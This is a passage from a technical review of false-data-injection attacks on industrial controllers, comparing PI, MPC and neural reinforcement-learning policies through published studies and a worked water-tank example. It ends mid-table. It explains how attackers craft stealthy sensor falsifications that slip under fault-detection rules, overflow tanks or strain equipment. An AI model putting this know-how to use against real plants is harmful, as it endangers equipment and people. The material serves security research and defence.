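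Oyama and Durand also propose a test that needs no spare estimator. At random times, the controller briefly aims for a slightly different operating point, and a mathematical measure of the distance to that point should then fall. In the reactor simulation with the constant false reading, the measure stayed fixed, which exposed the attack. On the example tank, the test would raise the setpoint to 1.05 m for a while and check whether the reading follows. The test can miss an attack, since a changing false reading might happen to move in the expected direction.

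Not every modification of this kind works. Durand (2018), in *A nonlinear systems framework for cyberattack prevention for chemical process control systems*, analysed three control designs and concluded that intuitive defences fail unless they satisfy a mathematical condition for resilience. One idea was to choose among control laws at random so that an attacker could not predict the response. Parker and colleagues explain that some states of a plant may require particular control laws, and that an attacker can exploit this requirement.

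### PI and MPC in the same building

*Vulnerability of Building Energy Management against Targeted False Data Injection Attacks* (Ge, Norouzi and colleagues, 2023) compares PI control with MPC in the same simulated building, a five-room commercial one with a heat pump in winter. The attack added an offset of up to 5 degrees in either direction to the temperature reading from the south room, where attacks had done the most damage in trials. An optimisation program chose the offset to make the heat pump work as hard as possible.

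| | PI, true readings | PI, attack | MPC, true readings | MPC, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared temperature error, south room | 5.06 | 6.09 | 1.68 | 4.28 |
| Mean squared temperature error, west room | 5.00 | 6.09 | 1.68 | 4.59 |
| Mean squared temperature error, centre room | 5.37 | 5.82 | 1.51 | 2.38 |
| Heat-pump energy in three months, sum of these rooms | 3,099 kWh | 3,089 kWh | 3,297 kWh | 4,067 kWh |
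| Estimated life of the heat pump | 15 years | 15 years | 15 years | 13.2 years |
| Valve operations, south room | 218 | 144 | 85 | 82 |
| Valve operations, west room | 216 | 220 | 61 | 95 |
| Valve operations, centre room | 33 | 980 | 16 | 15 |

The attack increased the MPC's squared error in the south room by 155% and the PI controller's by 20%, so MPC was much more vulnerable in relative terms. However, occupants feel the actual temperature, and in all three rooms the MPC under attack kept it closer to the setpoint than the PI controller did with true readings. In the south room, the typical error (the square root of the figure in the table) rose from 1.3 to 2.1 degrees under MPC and from 2.3 to 2.5 under PI.

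Part of the MPC's advantage may come from being compared with a weak PI controller. The PI controller in this study followed rules that switched the supply water or air between two temperature levels when a room was too far from its setpoint, and adjusted the room valves only if that was not enough. It missed its target by more than 2 degrees even with true readings, so it had little precision to lose. A better-tuned PI controller would probably have a smaller error without an attack, but the study doesn't show how much of that improvement would remain under one.

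The results for energy use and equipment wear are more mixed. The three rooms' energy use rose by 23% under MPC but hardly changed under PI. Having only two supply levels may have protected the PI system, because a false reading could not push the heat pump beyond the higher one. However, the PI controller operated the centre room's valve 980 times instead of 33, even though the false sensor was in the south room, where the valve moved less often than before.

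Ge and colleagues say the MPC treats valves more gently because it holds each valve position for five minutes before recalculating. This protection doesn't depend on prediction, so a PI controller could also provide it by holding its valves for five minutes.

The estimate of heat-pump life is the least reliable result. Ge and colleagues report that only three months under attack would shorten a pump's life from 15 years to 13.2, but they give no formula. If a pump's life is inversely proportional to its energy use, a permanent 23% rise in use would shorten it to 12.2 years. The published figure corresponds to a permanent rise of about 14%, which might be right if the two rooms missing from the results table were affected less. In either case, the attack would have to continue for the pump's entire life. Three months of 23% extra use would shorten that life by about three weeks. To lose 1.8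 years in three months, the pump would have to wear at about eight times its normal rate.

The energy figures may contain a mistake, because the west room has the same value, 1312.73 kWh, under PI with the attack and under MPC without it. The direction of the result is probably still correct, since energy use under MPC rose by 73% in the centre room and 12% in the south room.

On this evidence, an owner who cares most about comfort would choose the MPC, and one who cares most about the heat pump might choose the PI controller. The attacker's aim also influenced the result. The optimisation program selected offsets to strain the heat pump, and the controllers could have ranked differently if the offsets had been designed to wear out valves or make the rooms uncomfortable.

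*Sensor Attacks and Resilient Defense on HVAC Systems* (Tian, Sun and Qiao, 2023) simulated another building, where MPC had to make the cooling system's power consumption follow a target from the electricity grid. With true readings, the typical deviation from the target was 0.92 kW. False temperature readings that stayed within the tolerances of common fault-detection rules raised it to 9.76 kW, but the room remained close to its setpoint of 24 °C, so nobody inside would have felt the difference. The researchers ran a conventional PI controller only to establish the building's normal power use, so their results cannot show whether PI would have done better.

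### MPC designed for false readings

Standard MPC treats its estimates as correct. As a defence, Tian and colleagues propose min-max MPC, which allows for errors within a chosen range and selects the command whose worst outcome over that range is least bad. Under the same attack, it reduced the power deviation from 9.76 to 2.64 kW, and from 9.18 to 2.71 kW in a more detailed physical simulation. This method doesn't need to detect the attack, but it relies on the false readings staying close to the true values.

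In *Stochastic Tube-based Model Predictive Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Xiao, Chai and colleagues (2025) drop that restriction and allow false readings of any size. Tube MPC plans with stricter limits than the real ones, leaving a margin (the tube) that absorbs small disturbances and falsifications. Their version adds a detector for large falsifications. If the reported state is too far from the state predicted earlier, the controller discards the reading and sends the next command from a stored sequence.

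The first test of the new design used a simulated mass attached to a spring. Each sample had a 20% chance of being a false reading of random size, often several times the system's permitted range. Each controller's score combined deviation from the target with control effort, so lower is better. Over 100 runs, the average score was 7.54 for ordinary tube MPC, 1.66 for the min-max method of Tian and colleagues, and 1.19 for the new design. In related tests, the new design's score was within about 1% of an MPC's score without any attack.

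Xiao and colleagues then repeated the building test with no limit on the size of the falsifications. The power-tracking error was 15.29 for standard MPC, 11.75 for the min-max method and 8.76 for their own. The min-max method removed only 23% of the error, compared with 73% in the original test, so its protection depended heavily on how far the readings could deviate.

The new design also depends on the timing of the attack. Xiao and colleagues assume that each sample is falsified independently of the one before. They therefore expect five large falsifications in a row in only about 1% of runs, so the controller stores five commands. After discarding five readings, it accepts the next one, however strange, and starts predicting from it.

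A reading that stays stuck breaks this assumption. If the example tank's controller sampled the level every 10 seconds and its detector detected the initial jump, the controller would hold the valve near its normal position for about 50 seconds, then use 0.9 m as the level. New predictions would start from this false value, so the next reading of 0.9 m would look normal. The design would delay the overflow by less than a minute.

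The detector's threshold in the spring test is also high. It sounds an alarm only at a gap of 5.8, although the position may not exceed 5 in either direction. A mass resting at its target could therefore appear to be at its limit without triggering the alarm. This seems to be a matter of tuning, because a much lower threshold gave almost the same average cost, though an even lower one led to more wrong decisions.

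### MPC security in chemical plants

Much of the work on chemical processes keeps the MPC and focuses on replacing its false readings. Parker and colleagues describe controllers that switch to backup sensors after an alarm. These sensors are not connected to the plant network, so an attacker who controls the network cannot reach them. In another version, the MPC calculates all the commands for an operating period at its start. If the readings later become suspect, the plant follows the remaining commands without feedback and checks for an attack at the end of the period.

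The alarm often comes from a neural network trained on recordings of normal operation and of simulated attacks. Parker and colleagues report that such networks correctly classified between 91% and 100% of new examples in tests. *Process Resilience under Optimal Data Injection Attacks* (2025) argues that some detection methods apply only to particular MPC designs, and that the neural-network approach of Wu and co-workers needs a lot of labelled data and may not recognise new kinds of attack.

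An alarm threshold also has to suit the controller. *Simultaneous Analysis of Control and Cyberattack Detection Algorithms for Enhanced Operational Safety* points out that a larger falsification is easier to detect but can also push the plant further from its predicted path. A threshold could be safe for an MPC that reacts weakly to its state estimate but too high for one that reacts strongly.

How control is divided among controllers also matters. Parker and colleagues review simulations in which Chen and co-workers controlled two reactors in series with either one central MPC or several MPCs that exchanged information or worked independently. The independent controllers were the most robust to false readings but controlled the reactors slightly less well in normal operation. Similarly, in the Tennessee Eastman simulations, the design with fewer links between loops had fewer sensors whose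 false readings could shut the plant down.

In the same group's two-tier design, tested on a simulated plant with two reactors and a separator, three PI loops control the temperatures using sensors wired directly to them. An MPC uses those readings and networked composition measurements to adjust the feed and improve performance. When the detector signals an attack on the networked sensors, the system switches off the MPC, and the PI loops bring the plant back to its operating point. The PI loops' advantage comes from their wired sensors, so if an attacker falsifies the temperature readings too, the loops also have to switch to backup sensors.

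## What can an attacker do to a neural policy with small changes to its inputs?

Under PI control, a sensor on the example tank that always reads 2 cm too low does little harm, because the level settles only 2 cm too high. With a neural policy, equally small changes might do much more damage if an attacker spreads them over many readings and tailors them to the particular network. A learned controller would then be more vulnerable in that a smaller falsification could cause harm. Researchers have tested this idea many times, but mostly on robots and simulated walking machines rather than industrial plants.

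### How far a small change moves the output

Consider a policy with n inputs and one output, all scaled so that 1 stands for the full range of a sensor or valve. Near the current state, a change δ1 in the first reading moves the output by about g1·δ1, where g1 is the gain on that reading. The effects of all the changes add up:

Δu ≈ g1·δ1 + g2·δ2 + … + gn·δn

If no reading may move by more than ε, each term can be at most ε times the absolute value of its gain. It reaches that size when the reading moves by the full ε in the direction that matches the sign of the gain. The largest possible shift in the output is therefore

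max |Δu| ≈ ε·(|g1| + |g2| + … + |gn|)

This formula is exact for a linear controller, but for a neural network it is a good approximation only if the gains stay roughly constant as the readings change.

Suppose a policy has 50 inputs, each with a gain of 0.05. The absolute gains add up to 2.5, so a coordinated change of 1% in every reading moves the command by 2.5% of its range. If each reading instead moves up or down by 1% at random, most of the effects cancel. The typical shift is 1% times the square root of the sum of the squared gains, which is 0.01 × 0.05 × √50, or about 0.35% of the range.

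The coordinated change is about seven times as effective as a random one, and this ratio grows with the square root of the number of inputs if their gains are equal. Random testing would almost never find it, because choosing 50 signs at random gives the worst combination, or its exact opposite, about once in 560 trillion attempts. A policy that tolerates ordinary sensor noise may therefore still respond strongly to an attacker who knows the signs of its gains. Coordination matters less when one gain is much larger than the rest, because the attacker then needs to falsify only that reading.

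The physical effect of a 2.5% shift depends on how strongly the policy corrects it. Suppose this policy ran the example tank, with the level as one of its 50 inputs and 49 other readings that don't change with the level. The extra inflow would raise the level by half a millimetre per second at first. Because the gain on the level is only 0.05, the level would have to rise by a metre before its own reading cancelled the shift, so the water would rise slowly towards the rim. A PI loop with the same 1% error in its single reading settles 2 cm from the setpoint. Training would probably give the level more weight than this, but errors in minor readings can still add up to a large error in the controlled quantity.

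### Why a network's response is hard to foresee

An engineer can calculate the effect of a false measurement on a PI loop in advance because the loop's gains are fixed, but a neural policy's gains vary with the state of the plant. Suppose training penalises overflow so heavily that a policy learns to shut a tank's valve abruptly as the level rises from 1.79 to 1.81 m. Falsifying the level by 2 cm does almost nothing at 1.0 m, but near 1.8 m it can move the valve from half open to shut. An engineer who tested the policy only around the setpoint would measure a low gain and miss the abrupt response near 1.8 m.

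Policies that choose from a fixed list of actions respond even more unevenly. A small change in a reading doesn't affect the command unless it makes another action score higher, in which case the command jumps.

In *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of attacks and defences, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that neural networks are sensitive to small changes to their inputs because they depend on local gradients and because their nonlinear layers amplify those changes. They note that the effect is especially strong when a network has many inputs.

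A neural policy can have many more inputs than sensors. *ReLUSyn* (Kashyap, Iqbal and colleagues, 2021) studied a network that sets the insulin dose in an artificial pancreas. Its 74 inputs are the 37 most recent pairs of glucose and insulin values, recorded every five minutes. One false glucose reading therefore stays among the inputs for about three hours, and an attacker who keeps falsifying the sensor for that long controls half of the inputs. An attacker who falsifies one sensor can likewise control several inputs of an industrial policy that receives past readings.

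Kashyap and colleagues point out that small changes to two randomly chosen inputs may not alter the dose. They used an optimisation program to find the inputs that matter and the smallest changes that would shift the output, assuming the attacker knows every weight in the network. For the artificial pancreas, the program found about 7,000 successful attacks in less than a second. For two aircraft collision-avoidance networks, it found about 20 and 40, and the larger network took almost two hours. These counts show that harmful small changes exist and are easy to compute for a small network, but they don't measure the harm to a patient or aircraft over time.

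A neural policy's behaviour outside its training data is even harder to predict. According to Wu and colleagues, networks rely heavily on the assumption that new data will resemble their training data. False readings can break this assumption even when each one looks normal. For example, if the tank's valve has been wide open for a minute while the reported level has fallen steadily, both values are ordinary, but the combination may never have occurred in training.

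A policy can perform well on its training data and still respond strongly to small changes in its inputs. Suppose two level sensors always gave the same reading during training. A policy with gains of 0.05 on each gives the same commands on that data as one with gains of 5.05 and −4.95, because only the sum of the gains affects the output when the readings are equal. If an attacker raises one reading by 1% and lowers the other by 1%, the first policy's command doesn't change, while the second's changes by 10%. Common training methods tend to avoid such extreme gains, and sensor noise in the training data also discourages them.

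### One bad step and a bad sequence

The attacks described so far try to change a single command as much as possible. But the effects of commands accumulate in a plant, so the most harmful sequence of commands may not include any especially large change.

The example tank shows this even under PI control. Suppose the attacker can move the reading by at most 2 cm. Switching the reading every second between 2 cm too high and 2 cm too low makes the valve jump by 4% of its range each time, but the level moves by less than a millimetre. Keeping the reading 2 cm too low raises the level by 2.3 cm at its peak. To do the most harm, the attacker first reports a level 2 cm too high, waits until the true level has settled at 0.98 m, 2 cm below the setpoint, and then reports a level 2 cm too low. The true level then peaks 2.5 cm above the setpoint.

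Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalized this problem in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which a policy sees the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward. The state then changes with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. Their state-adversarial version adds an attacker who shows the policy a false state ŝ instead of the true state s. The policy acts on ŝ, but the next state still depends on s and the action. The attacker must choose ŝ from a set B(s) of states close to s, because the problem can become trivial without a limit. For the tank, with a limit of 2 cm and a true level of 1.0 m, B(s) contains all levels from 0.98 to 1.02 m.

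For a fixed policy, the value V(s) is the total future reward under the worst possible attack, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1. It satisfies

V(s) = minimum over ŝ in B(s) of the expected value of [reward + γ·V(next state)]

The minimum covers both the immediate reward and all later rewards, so the worst false reading may not reduce the immediate reward if it leads to a state where later false readings do more damage. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that applying this equation repeatedly converges, so one can calculate a policy's worst case exactly in a small enough problem.

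Finding a good policy is harder. In an ordinary decision process, some deterministic policy is best in every state. The researchers construct a three-state example in which the best ordinary policy earns nothing when an attacker makes one state look like another. A policy that acts at random still earns something, because its actions don't depend on its inputs. They also prove that under attack there may be no policy that is best in every state, so a designer may have to accept a worse result in one state to protect another.

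They also derive a bound on the damage. Let D be the largest difference between the policy's action probabilities at a true state and at any false state the attacker may substitute, on a scale from 0 to 1. If no single reward exceeds R in size, the loss is at most

2·[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]·R·D

The bound is a reason to train policies whose actions change little when readings change slightly, but it is a weak guarantee. With γ = 0.99, it allows a loss of about 19,800·R·D, although no attack could cause a total loss of more than 200·R. The bound is therefore useful only if D is below about 1%, though the loss can still be small when D is larger.

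Experiments with three simulated walking and hopping machines show how much the choice of attack matters. The researchers changed each normalised input by at most 0.05 or 0.075 and averaged the reward over 50 episodes. One attack changed the policy's immediate action as much as possible. Another used a separately trained estimate of long-term reward to choose the most damaging action.

| Average reward | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
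|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | 3,168 | 4,620 | 5,271 |
| Random changes | 2,915 | 4,480 | 5,648 |
| Largest immediate change of action | 1,505 | 4,469 | 1,140 |
| Lowest estimated long-term reward | 779 | 914 | 1,036 |

On Walker2d, the attack that made the largest immediate change did no more harm than random noise, while the attack on long-term reward removed 80% of the reward. A test with only the first attack would have made this policy look robust. On Humanoid the two attacks did almost equal damage, so targeting long-term reward doesn't always help the attacker much. The damage also depends on the quality of the attacker's value estimate. An attack on Walker2d that used the estimate from the policy's own training left the reward at 4,589.

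Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use an example to explain why the timing of an attack matters. A machine crossing open ground can lose nearly all its information for a moment and still recover, but the same loss on a narrow bridge makes crossing almost impossible. An industrial process may also have less room to correct a mistake at certain times, such as during a start-up or a change of product.

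### Robots and vehicles

Many attack experiments assume that the attacker can read the policy's weights, but Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*. They attacked policies trained by safe reinforcement learning, which teaches a policy to earn reward while keeping a separate measure of unsafe behavior, such as time spent speeding or outside a corridor, below a set limit.

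The attacker had 20 recorded episodes of normal operation and a simulator of the same task, but never saw the policy's weights or tested inputs on it. The attacker used these to build a substitute policy and a model of unsafe states, then used both to calculate the false readings. The attacker also had to read the current observations and change every input at each step.

The tests covered four simulated car and drone tasks and one driving map, each with three limits on the size of the changes. The attack caused more safety violations than random noise in 12 of the 15 combinations. At the largest limit shown for each task, the average total penalty for safety violations in a 300-step episode rose from 0.1 to 257 on one car task and from 0 to 256 on one drone task. The penalty is at most 1 per step, so the car and drone broke a safety rule during most of the episode. On the driving map, the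 average penalty rose from 0.01 to 12 in episodes of at most 1,001 steps.

In the three exceptions, random noise was enough to cause serious trouble. With a limit of 0.10, the drone in the running task had an average cost of 129 under random changes and 66 under the calculated attack. Some policies are so sensitive that an attacker needs no knowledge of the network, and ordinary sensor faults could be dangerous too.

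Measuring only reward would have missed much of the harm. On the driving map, reward stayed within 4% of its normal value, and in the drone task it increased as violations became more frequent. Total cost can also understate the harm. In another drone task, larger input changes made violations more frequent per step but ended most episodes early, so the total cost fell.

Fan and colleagues then attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 attacked runs, but in none of the five runs with random changes of the same maximum size and none of the 20 runs without an attack. Of the policy's 130 inputs, 128 were numbers that another network had computed from the camera image. The attack changed these numbers inside the robot's software, so the physical test, though valuable, did not involve false sensor readings in the industrial sense. An attacker would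 also have fewer inputs to combine if the controller read only a dozen pressures and temperatures.

An attacker in a plant might easily find recordings of its measurements and commands, because plants often archive them. A matching simulator could be harder to obtain. In tests with separately trained policies for the same task, attacks based on another policy's recordings worked about as well as those based on the target's own.

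An attacker can also choose which inputs to change. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Zhang, Duan and colleagues trained an attacking network to decide how much to change each of the 34 inputs of a simulated four-legged robot, including joint angles, speeds and body height. The attacker had full access to the policy and could change each input by at most 0.125. Each result below is the average reward from ten four-second episodes.

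| Average reward | Flat ground | Hills | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | 0.975 | 0.920 | 0.881 |
| Random changes | 0.967 | 0.903 | 0.872 |
| One-step gradient attack | 0.932 | 0.811 | 0.820 |
| Best of the other gradient attacks | 0.777 | 0.769 | 0.588 |
| Learned choice of inputs | 0.623 | 0.698 | 0.486 |

On flat ground, the robot fell in four of ten episodes under the attack with chosen inputs, in four under the best competing attack, and in none under random changes. The attack with chosen inputs is clearly more effective than random noise, but its advantage over the best competing attack is much less certain, because results varied widely between episodes and ten are too few to separate the two.

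These results come from machines that can fall or leave the road within seconds. In the Tennessee Eastman simulations, even a sensor stuck at a fixed value usually took several minutes to several hours to shut down the plant. A neural policy in a chemical plant could be as sensitive to its inputs as the robot's, but operators and interlocks would have more time to act.

### Power grids and buildings

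Experiments closer to industrial control are much rarer. At least six published studies disturb the inputs of learned controllers, four for power grids and two for building energy systems. Comparable experiments on chemical reactors are hard to find, and some may exist for distillation columns or pumping stations.

*Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021) covers two grid tasks. In the first, a policy regulates voltage on a standard 39-bus model grid (a bus is a connection point). Changes to its inputs with a combined size of 5% of the state could move its actions far from normal, although the power fed in at two generators hardly changed. In the second, a policy changes how the grid's lines connect. False readings cut its average reward by more than 75% and made the simulated grid fail much sooner. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning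 for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) also concerns learned grid control.

Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, simulated a 123-bus local grid with 20 solar installations. A learned controller set inverters, capacitors, transformer taps and batteries once an hour. They counted how often a bus voltage deviated from its nominal value by more than 5% over 50 simulated days.

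The researchers compared two ways of calculating false voltage readings from the network's gradients. One takes a single step along the gradient. The other takes 20 smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each, so it can adjust when the gains change.

| | True readings | One step | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −7.1 | −23.3 | −20.0 |
| Voltage violations | 650 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
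| Share of false readings at the limit | – | 92% | 44% |

The one-step method reduced the reward more, while the 20-step method caused more violations, so which attack is more damaging depends on the measure. The last row suggests that the gains varied within the permitted range. If the network's response were linear, the worst change would put every relevant reading at its limit.

The test may overstate how fragile the controller is, for two reasons. First, each reading could be changed by up to 0.1. If this uses the same scale as the voltages, a reading could be wrong by 10% of nominal, which is twice the permitted deviation and unlikely to seem small to an operator. Second, the controller may have been poorly trained, because versions trained with false readings earned more reward even when all readings were true. Chung and Zhang did not attack a conventional voltage controller for comparison.

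In buildings, an attack can change almost every action without doing much damage. In *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024) attacked policies that decide when to charge and discharge a simulated building's battery. The simulation used recorded weather and household data, and each policy had 31 inputs. With true readings, a policy that chose from 20 charging levels kept electricity consumption at 0.88 of what the building would use without it. One attack changed about 99% of the policy's actions, but consumption rose only to 0.91. Most of the new actions probably made little difference because they were close to the original ones, such as charging slightly faster.

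When the researchers instead chose the worst action at every step and forced the policy to take it, consumption rose to 3.27. This required input changes about ten times as large, including temperature readings wrong by several degrees, which an operator could easily notice.

They then designed an attack that tries to reverse the battery's direction, making it charge when it should discharge. They tested it on the same policy and on one that could choose any charging rate, changing each input by at most 0.05. Against the second policy, an attack that only pushed the action away from its original value reversed the direction in 27% of steps and raised consumption to 1.02. The new attack reversed it in 96% of steps and raised consumption to 1.24, so the building would have used less electricity without a learned controller.

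The policy with 20 fixed levels was much less vulnerable. The new attack reversed its direction in 26% of steps, and consumption reached only 0.96. The two policies had also been trained with different learning algorithms, so Broda-Milian and colleagues repeated the comparison with a single algorithm. Restricting the policy to fixed levels then reduced the attack's effect by about three quarters.

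## Does the weakness come from learning, or from high gain and thin stability margins?

The attacks on neural policies described so far exploit how steeply the command changes with the readings. In a linear controller, the gains set this steepness, and small coordinated errors in many readings add up in the same way. Errors can't add up across sensors in a PI loop, but only because it reads a single sensor.

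A linear controller's gains are also easier to work out than a network's weights. A linear law with 50 inputs and no memory has 50 gains and a constant, so an attacker could calculate all 51 numbers from 51 noise-free, sufficiently varied records of readings and commands. Each record reveals much less about a network with thousands of weights. The attackers of the wheeled robot trained a substitute policy instead, but they needed a simulator to do it.

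### One control law under two labels

For some plants, MPC and a neural network can be the same function. *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems* (Bemporad and colleagues, 2002) showed that for a linear plant with linear constraints and a quadratic cost, the MPC command is a continuous, piecewise linear function of the plant's state. The possible states divide into regions, and within each region the command follows one fixed linear formula. Engineers can therefore compute all the formulas in advance and let the controller look up the right one, which is called explicit MPC. *Explicit solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming* (Bemporad, 2000) reports that this version keeps all the stability and performance properties of the original.

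Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) are piecewise linear as well. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, written max(0, x). Take the example tank's MPC that assumes a constant outflow. It opens the valve fully below 0.5 m, shuts it above 1.5 m and has a gain of 0.02 in between. With y as the reported level, a network with two ReLUs gives the same inflow at every level:

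q = 0.02 − 0.02·max(0, y − 0.5) + 0.02·max(0, y − 1.5)

With the reading stuck at 0.9 m, the tank therefore overflows after the same 500 seconds whether an optimiser or a network sets the inflow. The result would be the same if reinforcement learning had found the network's weights.

Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, proved that deep ReLU networks can exactly represent any explicit MPC law of this type. They split each command into the difference of two convex piecewise linear functions. Each convex function is the maximum of several linear ones, which a deep ReLU network can compute exactly. That network needs only one more unit per layer than the plant has states, and at most one layer for each region of the convex function. Their example is a two-state oscillator whose MPC has five regions. They trained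 two networks, each three units wide and three layers deep, on 1,000 random points until the largest error was below 0.001.

The equivalence also holds in the other direction. Every ReLU network is piecewise linear, and *In Proximity of ReLU DNN, PWA Function, and Explicit MPC* (2020) cites a proof by Hempel, Goulart and Lygeros that every continuous piecewise linear function is the solution of some linear optimisation problem. The mathematical form of a ReLU policy therefore cannot by itself make it more vulnerable. The policy may still be a poor MPC, because the optimisation problem need not contain a sensible model of the plant.

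In practice, engineers usually train a smaller network that only approximates the MPC. If its command never differs from the MPC's by more than e, a false reading can move the network's command by at most 2e more than it moves the MPC's, however sharply the network's output varies between the true and false readings. In the oscillator example, 2e is 0.002, or 0.1% of the command's range. But as with any controller trained by imitation, the error may be much larger at states outside the training data, and false readings could lead to such states.

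To catch such errors, Karg and Lucia propose adjusting the network's command so that the next state stays within a set from which the controller can always meet its constraints. This calculation uses the reported state, so a false reading can defeat it, just as the reading stuck at 0.9 m defeated the tank MPC's 1.8 m limit.

### Optimal controllers with almost no margin

Control engineers knew long before neural policies that a well-performing controller can be fragile. They measure this fragility by the stability margin, which is how much the loop can change before its oscillations grow instead of dying out. The gain margin is the range of factors by which the plant's expected response to commands can be multiplied without making the loop unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop tolerates, expressed as an angle.

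The best-known example concerns linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control, which minimises the average of squared deviations and squared commands for a linear plant with random noise. An LQG controller combines a state estimator with a set of fixed gains. If the controller can measure the whole state and acts continuously, the optimal gains guarantee generous stability margins. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that no margins are guaranteed when an estimator supplies the state.

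His counterexample is an unstable plant with two states and one sensor. Let d be the estimator's gain and f the controller's gain, both calculated to be optimal. If the actuator is stronger than the model assumes by a factor m, stability requires

m < 1 + 1/(d·f)

Heavier penalties on deviations raise the gain f, and stronger disturbances in the model raise the gain d. Both gains can grow without limit, so the permitted error in the actuator's strength can shrink towards zero. With the penalty and the noise intensity both set to 1,000, d and f are each about 34, and an actuator 0.09% too strong makes the loop unstable.

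Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether learning produces the same result. They converted Doyle's plant to time steps of 0.1 seconds and searched for a linear controller with four adjustable numbers. The search took 100 steps from each of 30,000 random starting points, moving in the direction that improved the reward. To save time, they calculated the expected reward exactly from the model instead of estimating it from simulated runs, so the experiment shows what reinforcement learning would find with unlimited data.

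| Doyle's example | Optimal LQG | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 137,300 | 148,800 |
| Gain factors that keep the loop stable | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | 0.9633 to 1.0109 |
| Phase margin | 0.070° | 0.331° |

The learned controller was slightly less fragile than the classical one, apparently because the search stopped short of the optimum. Its fragility came from the objective, which rewards small deviations but not stability margins. Venkataraman and Seiler note that thin margins can arise on stable plants too.

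They then changed the training by multiplying the controller's command in each simulated run by a random factor between 1 − b and 1 + b. They repeated the search 20 times for each of five values of b from 0 to 0.4. As b increased, the margins widened and the average cost rose. On Doyle's example, stronger random disturbances make the margins narrower instead, because a disturbance pushes the plant from outside, while a wrong gain changes the loop itself. A heavier penalty on deviations also narrows the margins, so an obvious way to improve a reward function can make the controller more fragile.

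Sometimes the weakness comes from the plant itself. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) derives a lower limit on how far a controller learned from recorded data must fall short of the optimum. The limit depends on how sharply performance worsens when the design assumes slightly wrong plant parameters, and on how much the data reveal about those parameters. It applies to any algorithm that turns recordings into a stabilising linear controller, and giving the algorithm longer histories of readings doesn't avoid it. The limit can be high for classic fragile plants, and Lee and colleagues cite high-purity distillation as an industrial process this sensitive to modelling errors.

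### What a margin says about false readings

A stability margin describes errors in the plant model, not errors in the readings, but the two are connected. Suppose a loop becomes unstable when its gain rises by a factor m slightly above 1. At some frequency, one trip around the loop then returns a fraction 1/m of any oscillation in the reported value, exactly in step with it. If an attacker adds a false oscillation of size a at that frequency, the true oscillation settles at a size A that satisfies

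A = (A + a)/m, so A = a/(m − 1)

For Doyle's optimal controller, m − 1 is 0.0007, so the plant would swing about 1,400 times as far as the false signal, as long as it stayed linear. The learned controller would amplify the signal about 90 times at its own critical frequency, so here the classical controller is far more vulnerable to a bounded perturbation.

Raising the gain reduces the stability margin in any loop with a delay. If the example tank's valve acts 10 seconds late and the controller has only a proportional term, the loop is stable for gains up to 0.157. The gain margin is nearly 8 at the usual gain of 0.02, but only 1.12 at a gain of 0.14.

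| Example tank with a 10-second delay | Gain 0.02 | Gain 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| Outflow rises by a fifth, readings true | Settles 10 cm low | Settles 1.4 cm low |
| False ripple of 5 mm, repeating every 40 s | Level swings by 0.7 mm | Level swings by 41 mm |
| Always reads 2 cm too low | Settles 2 cm high | Settles 2 cm high |
| Stuck at 0.9 m | Overflows after 510 s | Overflows after 110 s |

Neither controller involves learning. The higher-gain controller performs better in normal operation, but it amplifies the ripple eightfold and gives an operator much less time to respond when the reading sticks. The constant bias does equal harm under both controllers.

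Wide stability margins do not protect against a stuck reading. Without the delay, the PI loop for the tank in the earlier examples stays stable however much its gain rises, and it amplifies a false oscillation by at most 15%. The tank still overflows 290 seconds after the reading sticks at 0.9 m, because a stuck reading breaks the feedback loop and a stability margin describes only a closed loop. Margins therefore matter mainly against an attacker who can make small, well-timed changes.

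### The same normal behaviour, different attack impact

Two controllers that behave identically in normal operation can respond differently to an attack. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Huisman, Lefeber and colleagues, 2025) constructs such controllers by using the plant's physics to replace some of the information a controller takes from one sensor with information from elsewhere.

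The idea can be tried on the example tank. With a fixed setpoint, the PI law changes the inflow at the rate

dq/dt = −0.02·dy/dt + 0.0001·(1.0 − y)

When the readings are true and the outflow is 0.01, the level rises at a rate of q − 0.01. The controller can therefore calculate this rate from its own command instead of taking it from the sensor:

dq/dt = −0.02·(q − 0.01) + 0.0001·(1.0 − y)

Both versions give the same commands when they start from the same level and valve position. But with the reading stuck at 0.9 m, the second version adds at most 0.0005 to the inflow, and the tank overflows after 34 minutes instead of just under 5.

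The improvement comes with poorer correction of disturbances. If the outflow rises by a fifth, the PI loop returns the level to 1.0 m, but the second version leaves it 40 cm low. The two are equivalent only when nothing disturbs the plant, which is also how Huisman and colleagues define equivalence.

Their test plant has four tanks. Two pumps supply water, and two PI loops control the levels in the lower tanks, 1 and 2. The upper tanks, 3 and 4, drain into them. The original PI loops read only the lower levels, but the new versions may use all four. For each set of attacked sensors, an optimisation program searched for the version that most restricts a stealthy attacker who knows the plant, the controller and the detector fully. The table measures this restriction by the sum of the squared half-widths of an ellipsoid that encloses every state the attacker could bring about.

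| Attacked sensors | Original PI | Optimised version | Reduction |
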